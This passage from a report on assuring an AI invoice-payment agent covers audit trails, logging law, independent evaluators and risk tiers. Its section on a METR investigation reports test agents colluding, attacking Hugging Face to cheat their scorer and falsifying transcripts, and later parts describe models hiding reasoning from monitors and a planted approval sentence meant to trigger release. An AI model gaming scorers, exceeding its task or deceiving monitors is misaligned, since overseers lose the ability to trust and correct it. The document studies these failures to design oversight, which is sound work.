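*Completeness* means that every action has a record. The team can check this for payments by matching the bank's reference in each trace against the bank's ledger. Suppose that in October the ledger lists 39,960 payments from the agent's account and the traces contain 39,912, with 39,900 appearing in both. The 12 payments that appear only in the traces may be ones that the bank later rejected. The 60 that appear only in the ledger, worth about £54,000, matter more, and the team could not have found them from the traces alone. The recorder may have crashed, or someone may have used the agent's credentials to pay bills without the agent.

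The bank's ledger covers only payments. To check whether the agent has read supplier files that it had no reason to open, the team needs the supplier database's query log. The team can compare the number of queries under the agent's credentials with the number of lookups in the traces. The comparison proves little if the operators are the only people who can edit that log.

*Integrity* means that nobody has altered the record since the event. The usual method is write-once storage, which accepts new records but blocks changes and deletions until a set date, even by administrators. The software can also include in each record a hash of the previous one, so that removing a record breaks the chain. The assurance team can recompute the chain every month. Neither method helps with a record that was false from the start, such as a wrong "match", so the team also needs to submit test invoices with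 known details and compare the resulting traces with what it sent.

*Timeliness* matters because the agent makes about 1,900 payments every working day. If traces reach the assurance team overnight, a fault that starts first thing in the morning and affects 1% of payments will affect 19 of them, worth about £17,000, before anyone outside the operators can see the problem. The team can measure the delay between the bank accepting a payment and the trace becoming readable. It should look at the slowest traces as well as the average, since the unusual runs may well be the slow ones. It should also check the clocks. If the approval system's clock runs a minute fast, a payment can appear to precede its own approval. An approval given just after the payment can appear to have come first if the clock runs a minute slow.

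*Context* is whatever a reviewer needs to understand the decision later. A trace from 2 March may look wrong in June because the supplier changed banks on 3 March and its file now holds a different account. The reviewer needs the supplier's file as it was, along with the payment limit, instructions and tools in force at the time. Instead of repeating all of this in 40,000 traces a month, the operators can save one copy for each version of the agent and put the version number in each trace. As a test, someone who wasn't involved could take 20 runs from three months ago and try to explain each payment from the record alone.

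*Custody* concerns who held the record between the event and the review. The assurance team should list everyone who can delete traces, shorten the retention period, or change the filters or sampling rate. If the operators can do any of these alone, someone outside their team should have to approve the change, and the system should log it. The assurance team should also draw its own samples, because an operator asked for "some typical runs" will probably leave out the embarrassing ones without meaning to.

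### Logging under the EU AI Act

For some agents, keeping logs will be a legal duty. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) says the logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation in use.

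Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions already subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of their existing regulatory documentation. The appliedAI Institute explains that Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. According to datenschutz notizen, providers must also tell deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and must give the authorities access to them.

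These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The Annex III uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, so an agent that decided individuals' loan applications would be covered. The invoice agent almost certainly would not be, because paying suppliers is not an Annex III use.

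Even for a covered agent, the legal minimum is a weak basis for assurance. A company that kept logs for only six months could lose the trace of a duplicate payment made in March before the supplier's year-end statement revealed it in December. The three articles also don't require write-once storage or give an internal second line the right to read the logs, so the company has to add both itself.

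### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises trying to reconstruct the incident from the company's records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

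OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a particular software flaw. It intended them to work in isolation. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began leaving messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it, and only secondarily to steal the answers.

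The investigators had generous access in some respects. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered their questions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. But the investigators had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves. They also could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions the investigators would answer.

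OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That set couldn't show how many agents had seen the message board but stayed out of the attack. After METR noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simpler search for agents that had used the board. METR ultimately estimated that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined the attack.

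To test for missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The method works because it starts from an effect and looks for its record. An assurance team could do the same with actions that it can't match automatically. For example, if 3% of the invoice agent's emails to suppliers had no trace, a random sample of 100 emails would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But METR's check covered only messages on that board, and agents had also communicated elsewhere. Many transcripts were also missing some of their agent's activity, so METR put its overall coverage of activity on the board at a bit over 90%.

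Integrity was a more serious problem. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and some found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All of these were small, obvious tests, and METR found no sign that agents had used the technique to hide anything important, though it could not rule out subtler cases. Write-once storage would not have prevented the tampering, because the entries were already false when the system saved them. The recorder for a high-impact agent therefore has to run somewhere the agent cannot reach.

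METR also had trouble establishing when agents acted and whether the message board was intact. Its transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, so the investigators estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation, and by then agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that ran it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had copied the board to separate storage as soon as it discovered it, METR could have ruled out any later changes, but not earlier ones.

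The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and relied on AI agents for much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR caught several errors, including a large amount of missing data in an early chart, and expected that others remained. Any second line that reads at this scale faces the problems of how often such evaluators go wrong and who should control them.

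METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time, around the start of 12 July. Its remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also disclosed that it had not wanted to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced its drafting and editing, although it stood by its conclusions. An internal team with a permanent right to the records has a practical advantage over outside investigators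 because it doesn't have to worry about being invited back, even if outsiders are more independent in other ways.

### How far to trust an agent's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they act. METR's account of the agents' motives depended on this reasoning. The investigators could have established from the agents' commands alone that agents attacked Hugging Face. The reasoning also showed that agents knew the attack was outside their task and joined partly to help the others.

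That evidence may have been unusually frank. The agents tried to falsify their recorded actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and METR was not sure why. They may not have expected the scorer to read it. Another possible reason is that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, because such training would reward them for writing reasoning that looks good. A company that starts scoring an agent's reasoning and tuning the agent to score well could make that reasoning less frank.

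OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, gives a further reason for caution. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes escaped detection in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. It stressed that the findings came largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions overall. It still concluded that developers need ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their chains of thought.

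Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Future models may be even harder to read. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried about Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra's own readability than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

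Less readable reasoning also makes it harder to tell whether an agent has improved. Suppose the invoice agent knowingly breaks a payment rule in 40 runs a month, and this is clear from its reasoning in 30 of them. After a model update, it still knowingly breaks the rule in 40 runs, but this is clear from its reasoning in only 10. A monitor that relies on the reasoning will report a two-thirds fall in violations, although the number hasn't changed. OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Some of that improvement is probably real, because OpenAI's other alignment tests also show improvement, but its size is uncertain because Astra's reasoning is less readable.

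The assurance team should therefore give more weight to reasoning that counts against the agent than to reasoning in its favour. If the agent writes that the account number differs but the supplier has probably changed banks, and then pays, a reviewer has good reason to open the case. If it writes that the numbers match, she learns very little until she compares them herself. METR found a similar problem when an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change in harmless terms. The AI model reading that transcript did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

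The invoice company may not have the agent's reasoning at all. Wang explains that the OpenTelemetry conventions do not expose a model's private reasoning, and that what a customer can see depends on the vendor. Since version 1.41, the conventions have included a count of reasoning tokens, the fragments of text a model produces while reasoning. A reviewer could use it to find an invoice on which the agent used twenty times the usual number, but she would have to work out what happened from the tool calls, the supplier file and the bank's ledger.

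## Evaluators the operators do not control

The assurance team receives 40,000 traces a month, too many for reviewers to read by hand, so evaluators have to read most of them. If the team runs the operators' evaluators, it will mostly learn what the operators already know. Building separate evaluators may not add much either, because they can still make the same mistakes as the operators' evaluators.

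### What has to differ

A second evaluator adds information only if it can correctly judge a trace that the first one gets wrong. Whether it can depends on its criteria, test cases, labels and underlying model, and on who may change its threshold.

The operators' evaluator checks that the account paid matches the supplier's account on file. If the assurance team uses the same criterion, both evaluators will pass a payment to a fraudster who has persuaded a clerk to change the account on file. The team could instead check whether the account changed in the last 30 days and, if so, whether anyone called the supplier to confirm.

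The operators' *test cases* are mostly invoices that have gone wrong before, and an evaluator that handles all of them may never have been tested on a credit note. Both teams measure their evaluators against *labels*, which record whether each run was right. If all the labels come from one clerk, both evaluators can score well while repeating that clerk's mistakes. Suppliers' statements of account would be a better source, because the clerk plays no part in preparing them.

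The assurance team should itself control the alert threshold, which is easy to overlook, and log a reason for every change. Suppose an AI grader (an AI model used as an evaluator) scores each trace for suspicion from 0 to 100 and raises an alert above 60. Anyone who can raise the threshold to 80 can remove many of the alerts without changing the grader, much as JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office ended a limit breach by changing how it measured risk.

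The research on shared errors suggests that changing only the underlying model adds less than a company would expect. A company may be tempted to stop there because that change may take an afternoon, while the others need people who understand invoices.

### Rules, drift tests, AI graders and experts

| Evaluator | Example for the invoice agent | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Flag any payment above £10,000 with no earlier approval | Every recorded breach of the rule, on all 40,000 runs, at almost no cost | Anything nobody wrote a rule for, and most problems in free text |
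| Statistical drift test | Compare how often the agent asks a clerk for help with last quarter's figure | Changes in overall behaviour, even when each run looks normal | Faults present since launch, and rare ones |
| AI grader | Give a model the trace and the payment procedure, and ask it to check each step | Odd sequences and some problems in free text | Faults outside what it reads or is asked about, and errors it shares with the agent |
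| Expert sample | An accountant reads 200 random traces | New kinds of fault, and mistakes in the rules themselves | Most rare faults, because the sample is small |

A drift test doesn't require a definition of a correct payment. If the agent normally asks a clerk for help on 4% of invoices, it should do so about 380 times in a week of 9,500. A drop to 285 is about five standard deviations below that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The agent may have become better at reading invoices, or it may have started guessing, and someone has to read its traces to find out which.

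Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, compared rules with AI graders on a simulated refund desk. A script handled 100 requests correctly under a written procedure, and Mohammadi made 300 faulty versions by planting one fault in each, so the correct verdict on every run was known. Eight fixed rules caught every example of four fault types, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility, and raised no false alarms. They caught none of the other two types, in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy, or added an invented promise to its reply. An extra rule about the order of steps caught all 50 runs in which the agent skipped the policy. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed, which shows that rules work less well when there is more than one acceptable way to do a job.

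The AI graders' results depended heavily on what they could see and what Mohammadi asked them to do. A mid-sized model that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the correct ones. When the fault had not changed the reply, it flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the correct runs they came from, so it could not tell them apart. The same model, given every step and told to check each one, caught all 200 of those faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. It still missed most of the invented promises, as the rules had. A smaller model flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all of the correct ones, so a company that compared only detection rates would have chosen a grader that could not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

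### AI graders on longer traces

Mohammadi's models were small and the procedure was short. On longer and messier traces, much stronger graders struggle to say what went wrong. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 148 large human-annotated traces, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Scores on newer tests are still low, though they are not comparable because the tasks differ. *CatchBench* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on naming the decisive mistake in 126 failed runs, and eight of the models were right between 33% and 45% of the time. The test cut long steps to 1,500 characters, which affected 108 of the runs, so some graders may have lacked the evidence they needed.

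Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten kinds of fault into five multi-agent applications. Their strongest grader, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the right kind 24.8% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. It almost never recognised a bypassed guardrail, where the software records a "pass" for a request it should have blocked. Giving it a fault-free run of the same task helped with some faults but not with that one. These graders had no examples to learn from, and better prompting may well help. But an evaluator that reads a false "pass", like one that reads the invoice agent's false "match", needs another record to compare it with.

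A grader that cannot diagnose a fault may still be useful, because a person can diagnose it after an alert. But evidence from live use suggests that graders can also be poor at detecting faults, though for a reason that a company can fix. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) reviewed conversations from their company's ordering agent for food and drink brands. In one batch, the automatic quality gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate marked none as failing, while people confirmed 23 defects.

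The AI grader behind the gate had recorded many such problems. Over 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about the customer's cart or the order confirmation step. But its form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded check. A more capable grader with the same form and gate would have changed nothing. This is one company's product, but an assurance team can test for the same fault by planting a serious error and checking whether anyone hears about it.

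A separate evaluator usually has something to find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) covers 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In most of them, the trace already contained evidence that would have stopped the run if anyone had used it. The systems detected a problem in only a third of the runs and never undid the damage. AI tools helped annotate the runs, so the proportions are approximate.

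### When two evaluators miss the same faults

Suppose the operators' evaluator misses a share m1 of faulty runs and the assurance team's evaluator misses a share m2. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is m1 × m2.

To drop that assumption, write a 1 for each faulty run that an evaluator misses and a 0 for each one it catches. Both evaluators miss a run only when the product of their two numbers is 1, so the joint miss rate is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. For a list of ones and zeros with average m, the standard deviation is √(m(1−m)). Therefore:

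joint miss rate = m1·m2 + ρ√(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2))

If each evaluator misses 20% of faults, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That is 4% if their errors are independent, 12% at a correlation of 0.5, and 20% at a correlation of 1, when the second evaluator adds nothing. If the invoice agent makes 40 faulty payments a month, on average fewer than two get past both evaluators if their errors are independent, and about five do at a correlation of 0.5.

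By the same formula, a weaker evaluator can be the better choice. If it misses 40% of faults but errs independently, the joint miss rate is 8%, compared with 12% for an evaluator that misses half as many faults but makes correlated errors. The weaker evaluator may raise more false alarms, which the formula leaves out.

Correlated misses also make it easy to underestimate how many faults went undetected. Suppose there are 400 faults over ten months, each of two evaluators catches 320, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Both catch the same 288, and together they catch 352. A reviewer who doesn't know the true total might estimate it from the overlap, as ecologists do when they catch, mark and recapture fish. That gives 320 × 320 ÷ 288, or about 356 faults, so she would conclude that only four had escaped when the real number is 48.

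The team therefore has to measure the correlation on known faults, for example by planting 100 faulty invoices and counting how many get past both evaluators. A sample of 100 is barely large enough, because if 12 get past both, the true joint miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 20%.

### Do AI models share errors?

Two large studies in 2025 found that different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.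 When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or with the same basic design.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI graders favour models similar to themselves. They measured similarity by how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Each of nine AI graders gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

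Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, but the pattern persists in newer ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would be. The formula gives a similar result. If two graders are each wrong on 8% of pairs, they are both wrong on 0.64% of pairs when their errors are independent and on about 4.8% when the correlation is 0.56.

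*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Together, the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent graders. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. Using a different type of AI grader does not necessarily help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper and faster kind of model, though the comparison covered only two of the cheaper models.

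Hossain and colleagues did find one useful mixture, which combined leading models with small open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The errors of the two kinds of model had a correlation of only 0.07. By the formula, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 3.6% of pairs, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. That is a modest gain from adding a grader that is wrong about a third of the time, and a majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than a majority vote of the mixed group.

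Hossain and colleagues measured correlations on pairs of responses, not agent traces, so an invoice company can't assume a correlation of 0.56 for its own graders. But given the studies of shared errors, it can't safely assume that graders from different makers have uncorrelated errors either. If the agent runs on one of these models, a grader from another company may accept the agent's mistakes for the same reasons the agent made them. Checking payments against the bank's ledger or the supplier's statement should help more, because those records come from people and systems with no connection to the agent.

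### 835 alerts and 3,000 clean traces

Suppose 40 of the 40,000 monthly runs (0.1%) are faulty, and an evaluator detects 90% of faulty runs with a false-alarm rate of 2%. It catches 36 faulty runs and also flags about 799 of the 39,960 correct ones. The team receives about 835 alerts, of which one in 23 is real. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 139 hours, most of a month's work for one person. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

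Mohammadi's best grader flagged none of 100 correct runs, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, so the grader may not be better than 2%. At 3.6%, the invoice company would get more than 1,400 false alarms a month.

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alert only when two evaluators agree. If each has a 2% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, only about 16 correct runs a month trigger both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 408 do. The team would still catch about 34 of the 40 faults, but fewer than one alert in twelve would be real. The team would often do better to have a simple rule, such as a ledger lookup, sort the alerts before a person reads them.

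Alerts cover only the faults that evaluators check for, so the team also needs people to read a random sample of traces. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of finding no fault in 3,000 random traces is (1−p)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so finding none in 3,000 traces supports a fault rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The *rule of three* approximates this upper bound as three divided by the sample size.

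A limit of 0.1% still allows 40 faulty payments a month, worth about £36,000. Reading the sample takes 250 hours at five minutes a trace. The result also assumes that the readers notice every fault. If they overlook one in five, the limit rises to 0.125%. The team also has to fix the sample size in advance, because a reviewer who restarts the count after every fault will eventually get 3,000 clean traces, whatever the fault rate.

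Reading more of the risky traces makes better use of the team's time, provided the team knows each trace's chance of selection. Suppose 200 payments a month go to recently changed bank accounts. The team could read all of them and one in 20 of the rest, about 2,190 traces in total, and count each fault in the second group as 20. If the team finds no faults in the second group, the upper limit on the fault rate for ordinary payments is looser, at about 0.15%, but the team has checked every payment where fraud is most likely.

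### Why a grader's calibration goes out of date

To calibrate an AI grader, the team runs it on traces that people have already labelled and records its detection and false-alarm rates. In principle, the team can then estimate the true fault rate from the share of runs flagged, using a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The team subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of runs flagged, then divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that is (2.088% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), which gives the correct 0.1%.

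For rare faults, the correction is too sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate to be usable. If the team had measured that rate as 1.9%, it would have estimated a fault rate of 0.21%, more than double the truth. The team would need about 75,000 correct runs with labels, nearly two months of invoices, to measure a 2% false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. Counting faults in a random sample takes much less work. As Zhang, Wang and Lei note, the correction also does not help when a gate flags nothing.

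Calibration also fails to carry over when the agent changes. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, used software tests to check code fixes from 35 versions of a coding agent, then had three AI graders judge the same fixes. All three graders' error rates depended on which version had written the fix. The graders wrongly accepted a larger share of the failed fixes from more capable versions, perhaps because a better agent's failures look more convincing. When Li corrected the graders' scores for a new version using error rates measured on the old one, the error in comparing the versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The correction divides by the gap between two rates, and because that gap is always less than one, it magnifies any change in the grader's errors.

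Software tests are an imperfect reference, and people have yet to review the fixes. But *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for the same conclusion. It recommends auditing random samples with known selection probabilities and using confidence limits that stay valid however often the team looks at the results. The researchers have not yet tried the method on real agent evaluations.

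The invoice company therefore needs fresh labels whenever the operators change the model, the instructions or the tools. Reviewers are likely to resent this because the work is dull and never ends. AI graders don't reduce this work much, at least for judging whether a new version is better than the old one. Li found that, with 80 labelled tasks, adding a grader's verdicts narrowed the uncertainty by only 5%.

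### Judging the whole run

Many serious failures produce a normal-looking result. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), GPT-5 completed 79% of simulated retail tasks when only the outcome counted, but 58% when it also had to follow the procedure. A Mistral model's score fell from 68% to 16%.

Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026) propose in *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* that banks judge an agent's complete run, which they call the execution trajectory. A bank first breaks the agent's work into capabilities, each a bounded set of actions with stated permissions, limits and evidence requirements. It then describes each job as a series of states and the steps allowed between them. A state holds whatever matters for control at that moment, such as who is acting and whether someone has approved the next step. Software outside the language model checks fixed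 conditions before each step, blocks any step that fails them and records the result in the trace.

The main example is an agent that drafts a credit memo for a company seeking a loan. It retrieves the company's accounts, calculates financial ratios, drafts the memo and releases it once a person has approved it. If the accounts are 26 months old and the policy allows 18, the software stops the run at retrieval. If the agent counts earnings twice and reports a coverage ratio of 2.82 instead of the true 1.82, a separate calculator finds the mismatch. If a retrieved document contains a planted sentence claiming that the credit committee has approved the release, the sentence has no effect, because only an authenticated approval record changes the state, and there is no permitted step from an unapproved draft to release.

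Suppose the invoice agent pays a £14,000 invoice as two payments of £7,000. An evaluator that looks at one payment at a time passes both, because each is under the £10,000 limit. An evaluator that reads the whole run can add them up and check for the required approval. But if the agent makes the payments in two separate runs, that evaluator will also miss the problem, so the company needs another rule that totals payments by invoice across runs.

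Szpruch and colleagues also want banks to watch for *orchestration drift*, in which the paths agents take change gradually even though no single run breaks a rule. An agent might start taking shorter routes, relying on one source or declining fewer tasks. Testing the invoice agent's sequence of steps for drift would detect these changes earlier than testing its payments.

The proposal's division of work suits an independent second line. The operators build and run the tests and propose thresholds. The second line sets the evidence standards, checks whether the tests cover the serious failures, and approves or rejects the thresholds. According to the proposal, the risk is that a second line with very detailed standards can end up designing the agents it is supposed to challenge.

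Szpruch and colleagues argue that AI graders can supply useful signals but should not be the main control where the stakes are high. An AI grader judges whether something looks plausible, as the agent does, so a fluent error can pass both. Their argument is persuasive for amounts, dates and approvals, but less so as a general rule, since Mohammadi's fixed rules missed a third of the planted faults, including 50 that the step-by-step grader caught. Some of Szpruch and colleagues' conditions also compare a score, such as alignment with verified knowledge, with a fixed threshold. If an AI model produces the score, its errors carry into the check. The invoice company could reasonably use rules to block payments and AI graders to find cases for people to read.

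The paper proposes a framework with worked examples but reports no results from a bank that has used it. Model-risk managers from several large banks reviewed earlier versions, which is some evidence that the framework is practical but not that it reduces losses.

### Should the operators see the evaluators?

Operators who can see an evaluator may tune the agent to pass it, even without intending to cheat. They change the agent's instructions, rerun the tests and keep whatever reduces alerts. After thirty rounds, some of the changes they kept will have improved the test results more than the agent's handling of invoices.

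*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what happens when software runs this loop without people. In an early prototype, one AI model rewrote the instructions of an AI grader to bring its ratings of computer code closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The grader then returned text without scores, so the software gave everything a default score of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the grader's usual 4s and 5s, the measured error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the software selected the broken version. In other cases, agents scored 100% by reading stored answers when their true pass rate was 68%, and a wrong label led the optimising model to delete correct compliance rules. These cases come from a single set of systems with small test suites, so they show how such failures occur but not how often.

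Keeping everything secret from operators would cause other problems. Operators can't build an agent to meet a standard they have never read, and they are often the first to notice that an evaluator is wrong. If the assurance team refuses to explain its alerts, operators will reasonably ignore them.

The assurance team can publish its criteria and show the operators the full trace behind every finding, but withhold some of the test cases, the exact instructions given to the AI graders and the choice of random samples. Internal audit, which is outside the assurance team, can inspect the withheld parts and judge whether they are fair.

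The hidden test cases also help to measure tuning. Suppose the team writes 400 test invoices, gives 200 to the operators and keeps the other 200. At launch the agent handles 97% of the visible set correctly and 96% of the hidden one. Three months later the scores are 99% and 91%. An eight-point gap is too large to blame on chance with sets of this size, so the operators have probably been fitting the agent to the visible cases. Each time the team explains a failure from the hidden set, it reveals that case to the operators and has to write a new one.

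Wahi also plants *canary cases*, which no honest agent can pass. For the invoice agent, the team could submit a test invoice with an order number that exists only in the answer file. If the agent reports finding the order, it has been reading the answers. The agent's access to the evaluators needs as much attention as the operators' access. The invoice agent should not be able to open the assurance team's instructions, test cases or scores. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their scorer worked.

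## Challenging an agent's risk classification

An agent's risk classification decides how closely the assurance team looks at it, so a team with good evaluators can still give too little attention to the agent that most needs them. The invoice company counts any agent that could lose serious money as high-impact, which brings it under the team, and then rates each of these agents medium or high risk. The team receives a medium-risk agent's traces overnight and reviews the agent once a year. It receives a high-risk agent's traces within minutes and reviews the agent quarterly, and the operators must compare supplier bank details with an outside register every day.

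### Why operators tend to choose a low tier

The operators propose the tier because they know best what the agent does, but they also bear most of the burden of a high one. If the register check takes three months to build, they have to explain the delay to the chief financial officer. The losses from a rating that is too low may never happen, and if they do, they fall on the whole company. Operators can propose too low a tier without being dishonest. An operator who writes "a manager approves every invoice above £10,000" is describing the design correctly, and probably believes that the agent works that way.

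An agent's risk tier can still depend on a judgement call when a formula sets it. *MI9* (2025), a proposed framework for governing agents while they run, includes an index of an agent's autonomy, its ability to adapt and its continuity from one session to the next. Each of these covers four capabilities scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 36 points. The index has four tiers, divided at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. With equal weights, 18 points give an index of 0.50 and put the agent in the second-lowest tier, while 19 points put it in the tier above. An operator who is unsure whether to score one capability 1 or 2 may therefore be choosing the tier. The index also leaves out how much harm the agent's mistakes could do, so an agent that files meeting notes could score the same as one that pays suppliers.

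### Tiers in the EU and Singapore

Under Article 6 of the EU's AI Act, a system is normally high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes hiring, education and credit. Article 6(3) lets the provider of a listed system conclude that it is not high-risk after all, because it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

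- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's judgement;
- it prepares material for an assessment.

None of these helps a system that profiles people, which always counts as high-risk.

Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before putting the system on the market or into service, and to give the document to national authorities on request. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires the provider to register the system. Under Article 80, authorities can re-evaluate the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk duties, but nobody has to approve the provider's judgement beforehand.

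That judgement can go out of date quickly. Suppose an employer builds an agent that files incoming job applications under the right vacancy. This is plausibly a narrow procedural task, and the employer documents it as one. Six months later an engineer adds a tool that scores applicants, so the agent now profiles people. An authority that asked for the document would learn nothing about the scoring unless the employer had updated it.

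The high-risk duties, like the logging duties, start in December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products. Those dates are 16 months and a year later, respectively, than the 2024 text planned. The invoice agent is on neither list, so a company that used the Act as its only test would give it no special controls.

Singapore's approach would cover the invoice agent if it belonged to a bank. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines for all financial institutions. The draft, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), asked firms to rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and to match their controls to the rating. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, the rating would influence how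 explainable a system had to be, and high-risk uses would need contingency plans. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters judged the draft generally less prescriptive than the AI Act but expected many firms to need major compliance work.

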